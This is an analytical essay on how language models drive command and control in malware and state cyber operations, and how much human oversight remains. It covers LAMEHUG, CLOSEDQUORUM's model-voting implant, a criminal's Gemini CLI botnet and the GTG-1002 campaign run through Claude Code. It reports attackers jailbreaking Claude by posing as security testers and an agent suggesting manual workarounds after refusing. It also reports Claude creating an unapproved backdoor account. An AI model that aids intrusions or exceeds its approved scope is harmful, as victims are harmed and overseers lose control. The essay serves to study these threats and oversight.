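# AI-Controlled Malware in State Cyber Operations and the Human Oversight That Remains

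## State cyber operations and the decisions people make in them

A state cyber operation is an intrusion into someone else's computers that a government orders or knowingly allows for its own purposes. Intelligence services and military units carry out most of these operations, some of them with contractors. For decades, people made nearly every decision, down to the individual command. An operator typed one, read the result and typed the next. This started to change in July 2025, when Ukrainian investigators found LAMEHUG, malware that got its commands from a language model. In a campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed that November, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to automate eighty to ninety percent of the operation, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*.

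What a government gives up by working this way depends on which decisions move to the software, and more of them move than an outsider might expect.

### One operation, from order to theft

In a hypothetical case, country A is negotiating a gas-transit contract with country B, and A's government wants to know the lowest price B would accept.

A minister or a cabinet committee first makes the political decision that the answer is worth the diplomatic dispute that will follow if B catches the intruders. The intelligence service then writes an order that sets the operation's scope, meaning the targets and actions it may include. Here, the team may copy files from B's energy ministry and the ministry's outside law firm, but it may not alter anything or target the president's office. A lawyer checks the scope against A's own law and may narrow it, and then a commander signs the order.

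The next step is reconnaissance, or finding out what systems, accounts and weaknesses the target has. Analysts work out who sits on B's negotiating team, and operators (who direct the intrusion, while officials authorise it) map the ministry's network from outside. Together they choose which organisations, machines, people or data to act against, which is called targeting. This takes judgement, because the assistant who circulates every draft is probably a better and less well guarded target than the more obvious one, the minister's own laptop.

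For first access, the operator picks a method, such as a forged email or a flaw in the ministry's remote-login software. If the best method is to use a flaw that nobody else knows about, the choice may go back up to the commander, because a secret flaw loses its value once a victim notices it. If it does, the operation waits at an approval gate, a point where nothing continues until a person consents.

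The machine that the operator lands on rarely holds the papers, so the operator has to move through the network, making dozens of small decisions along the way. These include which password to try, which server to leave alone because somebody is watching it, and whether to stop for the day because an administrator has logged in. The operator makes nearly all of them alone at the keyboard. Then the operator finds that the law firm's network also connects to a hospital's. Whether to continue is not a small decision, and the operator ought to stop there and call the lawyer.

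Once the team finds the drafts, an analyst who reads the language and has followed the talks chooses what to collect. The operator decides how to copy the material out and how slowly, since a large transfer attracts attention. The commander then decides whether to clean up and leave or to stay for the next round of talks.

Real services differ in who makes which decision, and a contractor hacking for a security ministry may never meet a lawyer. But the general pattern is plausible for any large service. People at the top make a few decisions slowly and in writing, while people at the bottom make many quickly, mostly in their own heads. The lower-level decisions matter too, because the hospital came up at that level.

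At every stage, people also decide whether to continue. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, serious escalation between rival states has been rare partly because human operators ran the operations and states could pause, redirect or abort them.

### Implants and what states use them for

A's operator works remotely, through an implant, which is malware left on B's machines to carry out later instructions. The operator reaches the implant through command and control, the means by which an attacker directs compromised machines and receives their results. Usually, the implant contacts a server at intervals, picks up instructions and sends back what it has gathered. Command and control also includes choosing what the machines do next, which is the sense that matters most when a language model is involved.

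The Intercept's *How the NSA Plans to Infect ‘Millions’ of Computers with Malware* (March 2014) describes implants used by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service. It is based on documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the agency. One implant logged keystrokes, another copied files from removable drives, and a third could delete itself after a set time. Programmers had written these functions in advance, but somebody still had to decide which ones to switch on and against which machine.

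The invented operation is espionage, because A wants to read data and B's systems keep working. An effect operation aims to disrupt, damage or alter systems. The NSA documents use the term "computer network exploitation" for espionage and "computer network attack" for effect operations. The Intercept describes a classified list of nine NSA hacking tools, of which six were for gathering intelligence, two were for attack and one was for defense. The two attack tools had modest effects. One blocked a target from certain websites, and the other corrupted file downloads.

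Pre-positioning lies between spying and sabotage. Suppose A's service also plants an implant at B's electricity-grid operator, reads nothing of interest, and keeps the access in case of war. Nothing breaks, but B may be unable to tell whether the implant is meant for spying or for later sabotage. The two can look exactly alike, since the difference lies in what A intends, and A may not have decided.

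### Language models, agents and agent frameworks

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a given text continues. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. Computer commands are also text, so a model that can draft a letter can also draft commands. It composes them anew each time, so the same request may produce different commands. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a research agenda from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) stress that a model takes in all its input as one stream and has no principled way to tell instructions it should follow from text it should only process. A model that reads a victim's files could therefore, in principle, follow instructions written in them.

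An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. It works in a loop. The model receives the goal and proposes an action, ordinary software runs the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. In the invented case, the goal could be "find the drafts of the gas contract on this network", and the agent would work out the many small steps that the operator used to take. Just Security distinguishes systems that mainly assist a human operator from systems that plan and execute an operation from start to finish. The same model can do either job, depending on what people connect it to and how often they check what it does.

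The agent framework is the software around one or more models that divides up tasks, runs the tools and records progress. Because it is conventional code, it is well suited to building in human control. Its programmers can, for example, make it hold any command that deletes a file until a person approves. Dotterrer and colleagues report that agents at first needed specialised offensive frameworks to complete multi-stage attacks, but that the most advanced models increasingly attack networks of many machines without one. An attacker whose model no longer needs an elaborate framework might still want one to keep control of the attack.

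### Automation before language models

States had released software that acted on its own long before 2025, and three cases show how widely the outcomes can differ.

Stuxnet, which a Belarusian antivirus company reported in June 2010, was built to wear out the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. Press reports have alleged that the NSA worked on it with Israel. The computers that programmed the plant's industrial controllers were unlikely to have an internet connection, so the malware's operators could not count on steering it during the attack. The security company Symantec explained in a February 2011 dossier that the makers therefore put everything needed for the sabotage into the program itself.

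Stuxnet followed a chain of conditions in which people had chosen every number beforehand. It first checked that it had found the right type of controller, attached to at least 33 motor-speed converters from either of two manufacturers. It then monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm that they were running in the expected range of 807 to 1,210 hertz. Two hours later, it drove them to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, then let normal operation resume. After about 27 more days, it slowed them almost to a standstill and sped them up again, and it continued to alternate between these two sequences.

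In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013), a specialist in industrial control systems, examined an earlier variant of Stuxnet that raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Its code closely monitored their condition. Langner infers that it was designed to stop before causing catastrophic damage, because the sudden loss of hundreds of machines would have exposed the attack. If he is right, the decision about how much damage was enough was also built into the code rather than left to a commander during the operation.

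Langner found nothing in Stuxnet that would have let its makers switch off the malicious code once it was on a controller. They could monitor and update the wider campaign through command-and-control servers, but Iran's telecommunications provider blocked those in August 2010, and Stuxnet then ran on its own. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines, some 60 percent of them in Iran and the rest across more than 150 countries. Symantec called the wider spread collateral damage. Langner, who traces it to contractors carrying infected laptops between clients, thinks the attackers expected it and welcomed the information it sent back. Stuxnet's conditions for sabotage were stricter than its conditions for spreading, so a cement plant without the right converters could have infected computers but no damage to its motors.

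The NSA had nearly the opposite problem, because it could reach its implants but had too many of them. The Intercept reported that the agency had 100 to 150 implants in 2004 and tens of thousands six to eight years later. In an August 2009 presentation, the agency said human "drivers" limited large-scale exploitation because people work in their own area and miss the bigger picture. Its solution was TURBINE, a system that would control implants in groups instead of one by one. In another document, the NSA described its goal as "potentially millions of implants" for spying and attack.

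The extract from these documents that The Intercept (2014) published describes a component called the Expert System, which picks the tools for a given implant and "executes the rules on how it should be used". Command-and-control modules then apply its decisions to the right set of implants. A user can request all details about an application without knowing where it keeps its files. TURBINE also helped break into computers. Sensors on internet lines alerted it when a target's traffic went by, and it sent data packets to the target's computer within a fraction of a second, which left no time for a person to approve each attack. People made their decision earlier, when they chose the email addresses, cookies and other identifiers that marked someone as a target.

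In The Intercept's report, Matt Blaze, then a cryptography researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, asked how anyone would know that such a system was working correctly and "only targeting who the NSA wants". The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions. According to The Intercept, TURBINE had been running in some capacity since at least July 2010, but slides about what a system will do are weak evidence of how people used it and even weaker evidence of how closely they monitored it.

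NotPetya was much less sophisticated but did more harm. In June 2017 it entered Ukraine in a doctored update to accounting software, copied itself from computer to computer, made the data on them unusable, and spread to other countries. In October 2020 an American grand jury indicted six officers of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, over this and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) put the losses of three victims at nearly $1 billion. Good Morning America (2020) reported that one of the three was a health system in Pennsylvania. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* cited estimates of up to $10 billion in losses worldwide.

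Loss figures cannot establish whether the officers wanted the damage abroad or merely did not care about it. Stuxnet spread widely but damaged only a narrow set of targets, whereas NotPetya damaged any system it managed to run on, and no one had any further decisions to make after its release.

### Fixed rules and delegated choices

As far as the evidence shows, all three programs executed rules that people had written. The rules could be elaborate, as in Stuxnet, or crude and destructive, as in NotPetya, but a person had specified both the condition and the action, which makes this fixed automation. In delegated choice, a person specifies a goal, perhaps with some limits, and the software chooses an action that no person specified.

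A rough test is whether someone who read the program carefully before its release could list what it might do. Symantec's analysts nearly did this for the part of Stuxnet that changed the motor speeds, working backwards from the finished malware to a diagram of its stages and timers. If an implant gets its commands from a language model, the same reader would find a written prompt and the model's address, but not the commands, because the model has not generated them yet.

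Delegating choices to malware is different from removing human control. On an infected controller, Stuxnet had neither supervision nor discretion. An agent that invents every command but must wait for an operator to approve each one has plenty of discretion under close supervision, although the operator's review may be less thorough in practice than on paper. An assessment of any case therefore needs to establish both who specified the action and who could still have stopped it.

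The boundary is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest in Las Vegas in which programs found, repaired and exploited software flaws with no human help. No person wrote those particular attacks, so in a sense the programs chose them. But Dotterrer and colleagues point out that the programs could handle only predefined file formats and classes of flaw, and did not carry over to the varied software and networks outside the contest. The organisers had set these limits and knew what the programs would encounter within them. A language model that may only pick one of four approved tools is limited in much the same way. People delegate more as they loosen such limits, and they delegate most when the goal is the only limit they set.

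This changes what the lawyer in country A can review. With time and a good engineer, a lawyer can inspect a target check like Stuxnet's and say whether it stays within scope, but nobody can inspect a choice that a model has yet to make. The lawyer can still review the goal, the limits on the tools and the placing of the approval gates, as well as the record afterwards if anyone kept one. Dotterrer and colleagues argue that existing governance frameworks assume either a human decision-maker or a narrow automated tool under direct human supervision, and an agent moving through a foreign ministry's network is neither.

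## What it means for a model to drive command and control

People use "AI-controlled malware" for anything from a program that a model helped write to an intrusion in which a model picks every command. For the lawyer in country A, these cases have little in common, because only in the second does a model still make choices after the commander has signed the order. To tell them apart, an investigator has to find out what, if anything, the model chooses while the operation is running.

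A model drives command and control, in the sense that matters for human oversight, if its output during the operation determines what a compromised machine does and no person specified that output beforehand. This can be true even if an operator approves every command. An implant that uses an AI service only to relay messages does not meet this definition, because no model influences what the implant does.

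One way to apply this definition is to imagine replacing the model with a different one halfway through an operation. The original model had some of the control if the infected machines might then run different commands, or the same commands in a different order, and it had none if they would carry on exactly as before.

### Five arrangements

Suppose again that country A's intelligence service wants the draft gas contract from B's energy ministry. The service could use a model in at least five ways.

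The simplest case is AI-written malware. A's programmers get a model to write the implant, they test it, and an operator then directs it by hand. At least one real group seems to work roughly like this. Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, tracks a group it calls UAT-9921, which has probably been active since 2019 and now uses an attack framework named VoidLink. The developers wrote VoidLink with the help of a code editor that includes a language model, but the group does not seem to use AI tools during its intrusions. Talos infers from the language of the code and its comments that the people behind VoidLink know Chinese, which is a much weaker claim than attributing it to the Chinese state.

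Swapping the model changes nothing here, because no model takes part in the operation. If A's programmers never read the code, a model has set conditions and actions that no person chose, and some of those could matter a good deal, such as whether the implant copies itself to other machines. A can deal with this risk in advance, because the code already exists and a careful reader can work out what it might do.

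An intelligence service can also use an AI company purely as a relay. Attackers like to hide an implant's requests for orders among connections to services that companies already trust. Cisco Talos, for example, is following a cryptocurrency-theft campaign that fetches its code from a published Google Sheets document. In November 2025 Microsoft described a backdoor named SesameOp that used OpenAI's Assistants service in a similar way, to collect orders the attackers had left there. The attackers had written the orders themselves, so the choice of model made no difference.

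In a network log, an AI service that only relays commands can look much like a model that chooses them, because in both cases an infected computer contacts an AI company. An investigator needs the malware itself or the provider's records to tell the two apart.

Delegated control begins with command generation. A's programmers write a task into the implant in ordinary language, such as "copy every contract in this folder", and a model turns it into a command while the implant is running. Different models may produce different commands for the same task. This is usually a small thing to delegate, but if the model mistakenly writes a command that moves the files instead of copying them, A has altered B's data, which the order forbade.

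In action selection, the model chooses the next action, either from a short menu or with no restrictions. The range of options largely determines how much control A gives up, which is mainly control over timing and sequence. In the invented operation, the operator stopped for the day because an administrator had logged in. If a model selects the actions, it decides whether to stop, and it can decide badly or never consider stopping.

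In delegated operation, the broadest arrangement, a person says what they want and an agent runs the whole command server. The agent sets up the server, sends commands to the infected machines, reads the results and repairs whatever breaks. The Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 also delegated at this level, though it handed over most of an intrusion rather than just the running of a server.

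These last three arrangements differ in whether the model chooses which action to take, how to carry it out, or both. A model that generates commands for a fixed task chooses only how to carry it out, while one that selects from a fixed menu chooses only the action, since programmers have already written the code behind each item. An agent that operates a server chooses both. It is hard to say which of the first two has more control, because that depends on whether choosing the wrong action or carrying an action out badly would do more harm.

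Models that give advice are harder to classify. Cisco Talos describes a credential-stealing program called VOLTA that uses language models to profile its victims and rank their most valuable assets. The model is advising if a criminal reads the ranking and decides what to do, but it would be choosing the next action if software acted on the same ranking without waiting for a person to decide.

### Why counts of AI malware mislead

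Published counts of AI malware mostly use a much looser definition. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents a Talos toolkit that searches records about malware files for traces of AI, such as stored prompts and AI providers' addresses and access keys. Fetterman defines AI-integrated malware as malware that uses, targets or exploits AI systems. This includes programs that steal passwords for AI services, in which no model controls anything.

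The toolkit separates weak evidence from strong. Its lowest tier requires only traces of AI, the next requires combinations of traces which suggest that the malware actually uses AI, and the top tier consists of named malware families with confirmed features. An AI provider's address inside a program would meet the lowest tier, but the program could be a relay, an unfinished experiment or a working command loop.

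Few known cases meet even this generous definition. Fetterman expected dozens of documented cases but found nine families, several of them only researchers' demonstrations, according to Infobae's *Cisco Talos descubrió un malware que consulta a cuatro IA* (2026). Months of searching with the toolkit added 20 samples that had not been publicly reported. With so few cases, a single one can change the apparent trend, so the details of each matter more than the total.

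### LAMEHUG and tasks fixed in advance

The LAMEHUG malware is the clearest state case and one of the most modest. On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails carrying the malware to government bodies. According to The Hacker News (2025), the emails came from compromised accounts and impersonated ministry officials.

SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from the Ukrainian state service that CERT-UA belongs to, reports that the program gathered basic information about the computer, including its hardware, running processes and network connections. It then searched the Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders for Office, text and PDF files, and sent them to the attackers. It got commands from a model by sending it written descriptions of what it needed.

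LAMEHUG used Qwen2.5-Coder, according to *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and LAMEHUG reached this one through Hugging Face, an American company's site that hosts published models. The malware, which CERT-UA linked to Russia, was used to attack Ukraine, possibly without either company's knowledge.

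This is almost pure command generation, since the model only worded the commands. The attackers chose the ministries, wrote the false emails, and decided which facts to collect, which folders to search, which file types to take and where to send them. Nothing in SSSCIP's account indicates that the model read the stolen documents or changed the plan because of something it found. The attackers also used conventional command-and-control infrastructure, hosted on legitimate systems they had compromised.

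An ordinary script could have done all of this. Listing a computer's processes and copying its documents are decades-old techniques, so the model gave the attackers little that they could not have written themselves in an afternoon. They may have wanted commands that varied between machines, which makes malware harder to recognise, or they may just have been testing the idea on a live target.

MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, makes the program sound more independent than it was. It describes commands for reconnaissance, data theft and system manipulation as generated "dynamically" and in real time. That is a fair description of when the commands were generated, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the malware decided what to do, when people had decided that before they sent the first email.

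CERT-UA linked the activity with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that SSSCIP describes as under the control of Russian special services. Mishcon de Reya points out that CERT-UA did not give its reasons. Others tend to drop the "moderate confidence" qualification when they repeat the finding. MITRE's entry, for example, attributes the malware to APT28 without it. Google's threat-intelligence group gave the attribution some further support in November 2025, when it also attributed the malware, which it calls PROMPTSTEAL, to APT28. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

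There is good evidence that somebody used LAMEHUG against the Ukrainian government, and reasonable evidence that the attacker was a Russian state group. It is less clear how well the malware worked, because SSSCIP describes the emails and the program's functions but doesn't say how many machines it infected or how many files it stole.

### PROMPTSPY and the other programs that called Gemini

Google's November 2025 report also described PROMPTFLUX, a program that prompted Gemini, Google's own model, to rewrite the program's code to make it harder for antivirus software to recognise. Google considered PROMPTFLUX unfinished and saw no sign that it could break into a victim's network. In February 2026, Google described HONESTCUE, which sent Gemini a fixed request for code and then ran the code it returned.

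HONESTCUE is another example of command generation, but its model generates a longer piece of code instead of a single command. PROMPTFLUX is harder to fit to the definition. Swapping its model would change the program's code, but the program would still try to do the same things to the victim, because the model controlled only the disguise. That is a good reason to apply the swap test to what the program does to its victim and ignore what its code looks like.

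The Slovak security company ESET described a different use in February 2026. PROMPTSPY is an Android program built mainly to let an attacker see and operate a phone remotely. It has to stay open to be useful, but the steps for keeping an app open differ by make of phone, so a fixed list of taps would fail on many of them. PROMPTSPY instead sends Gemini a description of the screen, and Gemini returns the next tap. The program carries out the tap, describes the new screen, and repeats the process until the steps are complete.

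Unlike LAMEHUG's model, PROMPTSPY's model reacts to results, as an agent does, so PROMPTSPY is an example of action selection. But its developers set the model's goal, which is only to secure the app. The model has real discretion in how it does this, but once the app is secure, the attacker controls the espionage or theft, deciding what to look at, copy and press. Describing PROMPTSPY as "AI-driven" would therefore be accurate for that first task but not for almost everything the victim would care about.

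There is also little evidence that PROMPTSPY has been used. ESET had not detected the program on its customers' devices and thought it might be a proof of concept, although a website for distributing it suggested that its intended victims were in Argentina. The motive appeared to be financial. ESET judged with medium confidence that the developers worked in a Chinese-speaking environment, but did not attribute the program to a state.

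### CLOSEDQUORUM and a menu of three actions

CLOSEDQUORUM, a criminal tool for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, comes closest to the popular idea of malware that runs itself. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes it as the first publicly documented Windows implant, as far as Talos knows, that lets a panel of commercial language models choose its next action.

Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) describes how the implant contacts up to four models in turn (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) and prompts each to choose from a fixed menu: steal data, inject code, or establish persistence, which means arranging to survive a restart. Each reply counts as one vote, and the implant carries out the action with the most votes. If there is a tie, it gives priority to DeepSeek's choice, then Qwen's, Mistral's and Gemini's.

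The tie rule gives DeepSeek more power than the other models. With four votes and three options, the only possible tie is two against two, and DeepSeek's choice, which is always one of the tied pair, wins. SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote* explains that the later models can break a tie only if DeepSeek refuses, is unavailable or returns something the implant cannot read. An operator who supplied a key for only one provider would have no panel. Four models that read the same request may well tend to agree, in which case voting adds less independent judgement than four separate opinions would. The panel may be more useful as a safeguard for when a model does not answer.

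Someone who reads the program can list everything it might do, because each option runs code that a person wrote. The models choose only the order of the actions. With three options in each of five rounds, there are 243 possible sequences, but the models cannot add a fourth action or steal something that the developer did not think of. LAMEHUG's model, by contrast, could write any command but could not choose its task.

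A short menu can also prevent a model from acting cautiously, because none of the three options, stealing, injecting and persisting, is to stop. When the operator in the invented case found that the law firm's network connected to a hospital's, the right decision was to do nothing and call the lawyer. A model limited to those options could not have made that decision, however well it understood the situation.

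Fetterman writes that the implant delegates "the complete dynamic operation" to AI, and that no humans take part in the session. This is mostly right about what happens after installation, when the implant needs no further orders from a person and no command server run by the attacker. But someone still has to choose the victims and get the implant onto their machines, and the developer has already decided what is worth stealing. The models' decisions, their reasoning and the stolen data all go through a webhook to the operator's channel on Discord, a chat service. A webhook carries messages only one way, so an operator could use it to watch the theft but not to redirect it.

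It is uncertain whether any of this works in practice. Talos studied the program by static analysis, which means reading the code without running it against a victim. The publicly circulating copy had placeholders for the access keys and the Discord address, so Talos never saw the whole loop run. Development versions included a way to build real keys into the program, which led Talos to conclude that the developer meant to supply a separate copy to each criminal customer. Traces in the code led to posts on criminal forums, dating back to 2025, about payment-card fraud. Talos has not confirmed any live use, and nothing in this evidence suggests state involvement.

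Infobae reports Talos's view that in less than a year, AI in this kind of malware went from an optional feature to an orchestrator with no human operator. That seems right about what designers have tried, but it is a poor guide to what states do, because the most independent design on record belongs to criminals and may never have stolen anything. Fetterman is more careful about the design's limits, noting that it replaces some human limitations with those of models and infrastructure, including refusals and closed accounts.

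### A botnet run by written instruction

The fullest record of a model running a command server is a set of logs from a Russian-speaking criminal known as "bandcampro". *Six Minutes to Compromise*, by the security company Trend Micro's TrendAI, analyses 200 of his sessions with Gemini CLI, a text-based Google agent, from 19 March to 21 April 2026. He used the agent to operate a botnet, a set of infected computers under common control, made up of eight machines in a dental clinic. He also got access to the clinic's database.

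The operator worked through Gemini and never typed a command into the server. When he asked in Russian which machines were online, Gemini queried the server and reported back. When he asked what files were on the doctor's computer, Gemini sent that machine the command to list them. He chose the machine and the task both times, so Gemini did little more than LAMEHUG's model had done, except that a person was present. But he also asked what interesting files a front-desk computer had. That request delegated more, because Gemini had to decide what to look for and what counted as interesting. How much he delegated could therefore change from one request to the next without any change in the software.

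The operator delegated the most work to Gemini when he moved the botnet to a new server. Firewalls and antivirus programs had begun to block the old connections, so he decided to change the design. On 23 March he had Gemini summarise how the existing system worked. He then started a session with one short instruction to study the move, and Gemini unpacked the files, started the new server and did all the debugging.

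TrendAI's figure of six minutes covers only the setup of the new server. By its timeline, the operator gave the instruction at 12:42 and the server was running at 12:48. When he came back from a break at 14:20, Gemini reported that no infected machine had connected. At 15:12 it found that traffic was being split between the old server and the new one and, in a reversal of their usual roles, told him to shut down the old one. He did so, and by 15:22 all the machines were back. The whole job took two hours and forty minutes, including his break, which is still quick for someone who did none of the technical work.

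TrendAI calculates that the criminal produced 11 percent of the text in the logs and the AI 89 percent. It also says that the AI wrote twelve times as many words as he did, although those shares imply about eight times. The discrepancy hardly matters, because neither number measures control. A person can make a decision in a few words, such as "shut it down." TrendAI also estimates that the AI did 80 percent of the architectural design, 90 percent of the diagnosis and debugging, and all of the coding and running of commands. These estimates are closer to a measure of control, but they still describe who did the work, and the criminal chose the victims and the purpose.

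A better measure might be how often he accepted the agent's suggestions. During the server move alone, Gemini made 59 suggestions or improvements that he had not asked for, but TrendAI does not report how many he accepted. If he accepted nearly all of them without much thought, the agent was shaping the operation as well as carrying it out. At least one kind of collection no longer needed a decision from him, because he had told the agent to save any credentials it found without asking.

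Gemini's safeguards were one limit on what the operator could do. He got around some of them, but the agent refused when he asked whether it could build a program that would spread by itself and infect as many machines as possible. When he could not work around a refusal, he moved on to other tasks. Sometimes, though, the agent declined a step and then suggested how he might do it by hand. There were also ordinary failures. An attempt to get into a company with a victim's stolen passwords failed because the session grew so long that the model lost track of the task.

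Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*, an earlier report on the man, describes a solo fraudster who ran a Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers for supporters of Donald Trump. From September 2025 he used AI to automate the channel's posts, credential theft and a cryptocurrency fraud. His language is not enough to attribute the operation to the Russian state. He had no commander, lawyer or written scope. A state service could use the same agent with all three or without them.

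### Delegation in state and criminal hands

LAMEHUG is the only one of these four cases that investigators attribute to a state, and its model determined only how the malware carried out its tasks, not which tasks it carried out. The criminal cases delegate more to the model, but one is a sample that may never have worked and another is a phone program that may be a demonstration. Only bandcampro's botnet combines broad delegation with confirmed live use, and it was a small operation with eight machines.

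States may appear more cautious than criminals only because they hide their use of models better. Investigators learned so much about bandcampro because they obtained his logs, which a competent intelligence service would try hard not to leave behind. A service could also run an agent on its own computers and send ordinary commands to ordinary implants. A victim who examined an implant would then find no trace of a model, even if the model had chosen every step.

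| Case | Arrangement | Who found it | Attribution and confidence | Use observed | What the model chose | What a person still decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG (July 2025) | Command generation | CERT-UA | APT28, a Russian state group; moderate confidence | Yes, in emails to Ukrainian government bodies | The wording of commands | Victims, tasks, folders, file types and destination of the data |
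| PROMPTSPY (February 2026) | Action selection within one chore | ESET | Developers in a Chinese-speaking environment, medium confidence; apparent financial motive | Not confirmed | Which taps would keep the app open | The goal of the chore, and everything done with the phone afterwards |
| CLOSEDQUORUM (September 2026) | Action selection from a fixed menu | Fetterman, at Cisco Talos | Criminal developer; traces in the code lead to card-fraud forums | Not confirmed; the public sample had placeholder keys | Which of three actions came next | Victims, the menu, the code for each action and the tie rule |
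| bandcampro's botnet (March–April 2026) | Delegated operation | TrendAI | Solo Russian-speaking criminal, known from his own session logs | Yes, on eight computers in a dental clinic | Commands, server set-up, repairs and some judgements about which files mattered | Victims, purpose, when to move the server and most individual tasks |

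## How much people decided in the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

LAMEHUG's developers used a model only to word commands. Two months after Ukraine discovered the malware, Anthropic caught another group using its coding agent, Claude Code, for most of the work of breaking into organisations, from mapping their networks to sorting the stolen files. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Almost everything known about the case comes from Anthropic, chiefly from its 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and a shorter post of the same title on its website.

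### The campaign and the framework behind it

In mid-September 2025 one of Anthropic's automated monitoring systems flagged suspicious activity. Anthropic's investigators spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts, and notifying victims and authorities. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most attempts failed, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities, told a House hearing on 17 December 2025 that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. His testimony is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

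Before the first attack, people in the group built an agent framework around Claude Code. It connected the model to ordinary open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building this framework was the hardest part of the system and took a lot of human labour.

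Such frameworks can make a large difference. AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks* describes tests in which language models using a toolkit named Incalmo fully compromised five of ten networks and partially compromised four more. Without the toolkit, they failed almost completely. Any estimate of human involvement that starts with the first attack therefore leaves out the work of building the framework, which is some of the most important work people do.

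### What happened in the six phases

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. People dominated the first, in which an operator entered a target and the framework set Claude to work, often on several targets at once. Because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, the operators also had to deceive it by presenting the attack as legitimate security testing. According to VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon*, Klein told the Wall Street Journal that the hackers attacked "literally with the click of a button". That may be true of the launch, but people had already picked the target and built the framework.

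During reconnaissance, Claude catalogued each target's systems, studied how users logged in, and looked for possible weaknesses, keeping a separate record for each target. In one of the successful intrusions, it also mapped the internal network and identified valuable systems, such as databases. People gave little guidance at this stage, but Klein told CyberScoop that Claude sent back a list of its findings and did not start testing the target's defences until a person had reviewed it.

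In the third phase, Claude looked for a weakness, wrote and tested code to exploit it, and prepared a report. An operator read the report and approved the attack. Claude then broke into the target's systems and began exploring them.

In the fourth phase, Claude collected credentials (usernames, passwords and the digital certificates that serve the same purpose) from the victim's systems. It tried them elsewhere on the network and worked out which systems each one gave access to. People reviewed the collection and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems.

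Anthropic considers data collection, the fifth phase, the most autonomous. Against one technology company, Claude queried databases, extracted records, identified proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value. An analyst did this work in the invented operation, but in this campaign a person came in at the end to approve what the group would take.

Claude also wrote documentation throughout the campaign, though Anthropic counts this as the sixth phase. The files recorded systems, credentials, stolen data and progress so that another operator could take over. Anthropic found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams for longer-term work. The company can see only what happens through Claude, so it cannot tell how many people were in those teams or what they decided.

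The report is less clear about what moved an attack from one phase to the next. It describes Claude as the orchestrator that split the attack into tasks, but also as an engine inside a larger program whose logic tracked progress and managed the transitions. mbgsec (2025), an annotated reading of the report, raises the question of how a model that orchestrated the attack could have lacked the wider malicious context, as Anthropic says it did. Part of the answer may be that the group used many accounts, each running a separate instance of the model. An instance can test a password without being given any context about the rest of the campaign, though one that divides up the whole job would presumably be given much more.

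How much the group delegated depends partly on what moved each attack from reconnaissance to exploitation. If conventional code did, people had fixed that sequence beforehand, much as Stuxnet's makers fixed its timers. If Claude judged when a phase was complete, it was making a choice that people used to make. Anthropic's description is compatible with either, or with a mixture.

### The decisions people kept

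Anthropic's post puts the number of critical human decisions at "perhaps 4-6" per hacking campaign. The full report names four:

- choosing the target
- approving the move from reconnaissance to exploitation
- authorising the use of stolen credentials to move through the network
- settling what data to take and keep

The details suggest that some of the approvals came later, or covered less, than this list of four decisions implies, though a cautious intelligence service might well reserve the same four for people.

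In Anthropic's worked example, the operator approved exploitation only after Claude had written the attack code and confirmed that it worked by getting a response from the target's system. The operator could still prevent the break-in, but the lawyer in country A might reasonably say that the intrusion began with that test.

The report is inconsistent about when people approved the use of stolen credentials. According to its overview, people authorised using them to move through the network. But in its account of the credential phase, Claude tested them across many systems and chose its own next targets, and people authorised access only to particularly sensitive systems. These accounts conflict because testing a stolen password already involves using it. Perhaps the operators gave one general approval at the start of the phase and stepped in again only for exceptions, which would be much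 looser control than approving each move.

Approval of the data came even later. In the report's database example, Claude logged in, copied account details, created an account the group could use to return, and downloaded the results to a "local system". The operator approved the final selection only after Claude had also sorted and summarised the data. MITRE's catalogue entry on the campaign treats the local files as a holding area that Claude filled before any data left the victim's network. If the local system was instead the attackers' own machine, the data had already been stolen by the time the operator gave approval, and the operator was only choosing which data to keep.

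Creating the new account in that example changed the victim's system, and the example shows no separate approval for that step. Under an order like country A's, an agent that did this would have exceeded its scope before its operator knew.

### What the 80 to 90 percent counts

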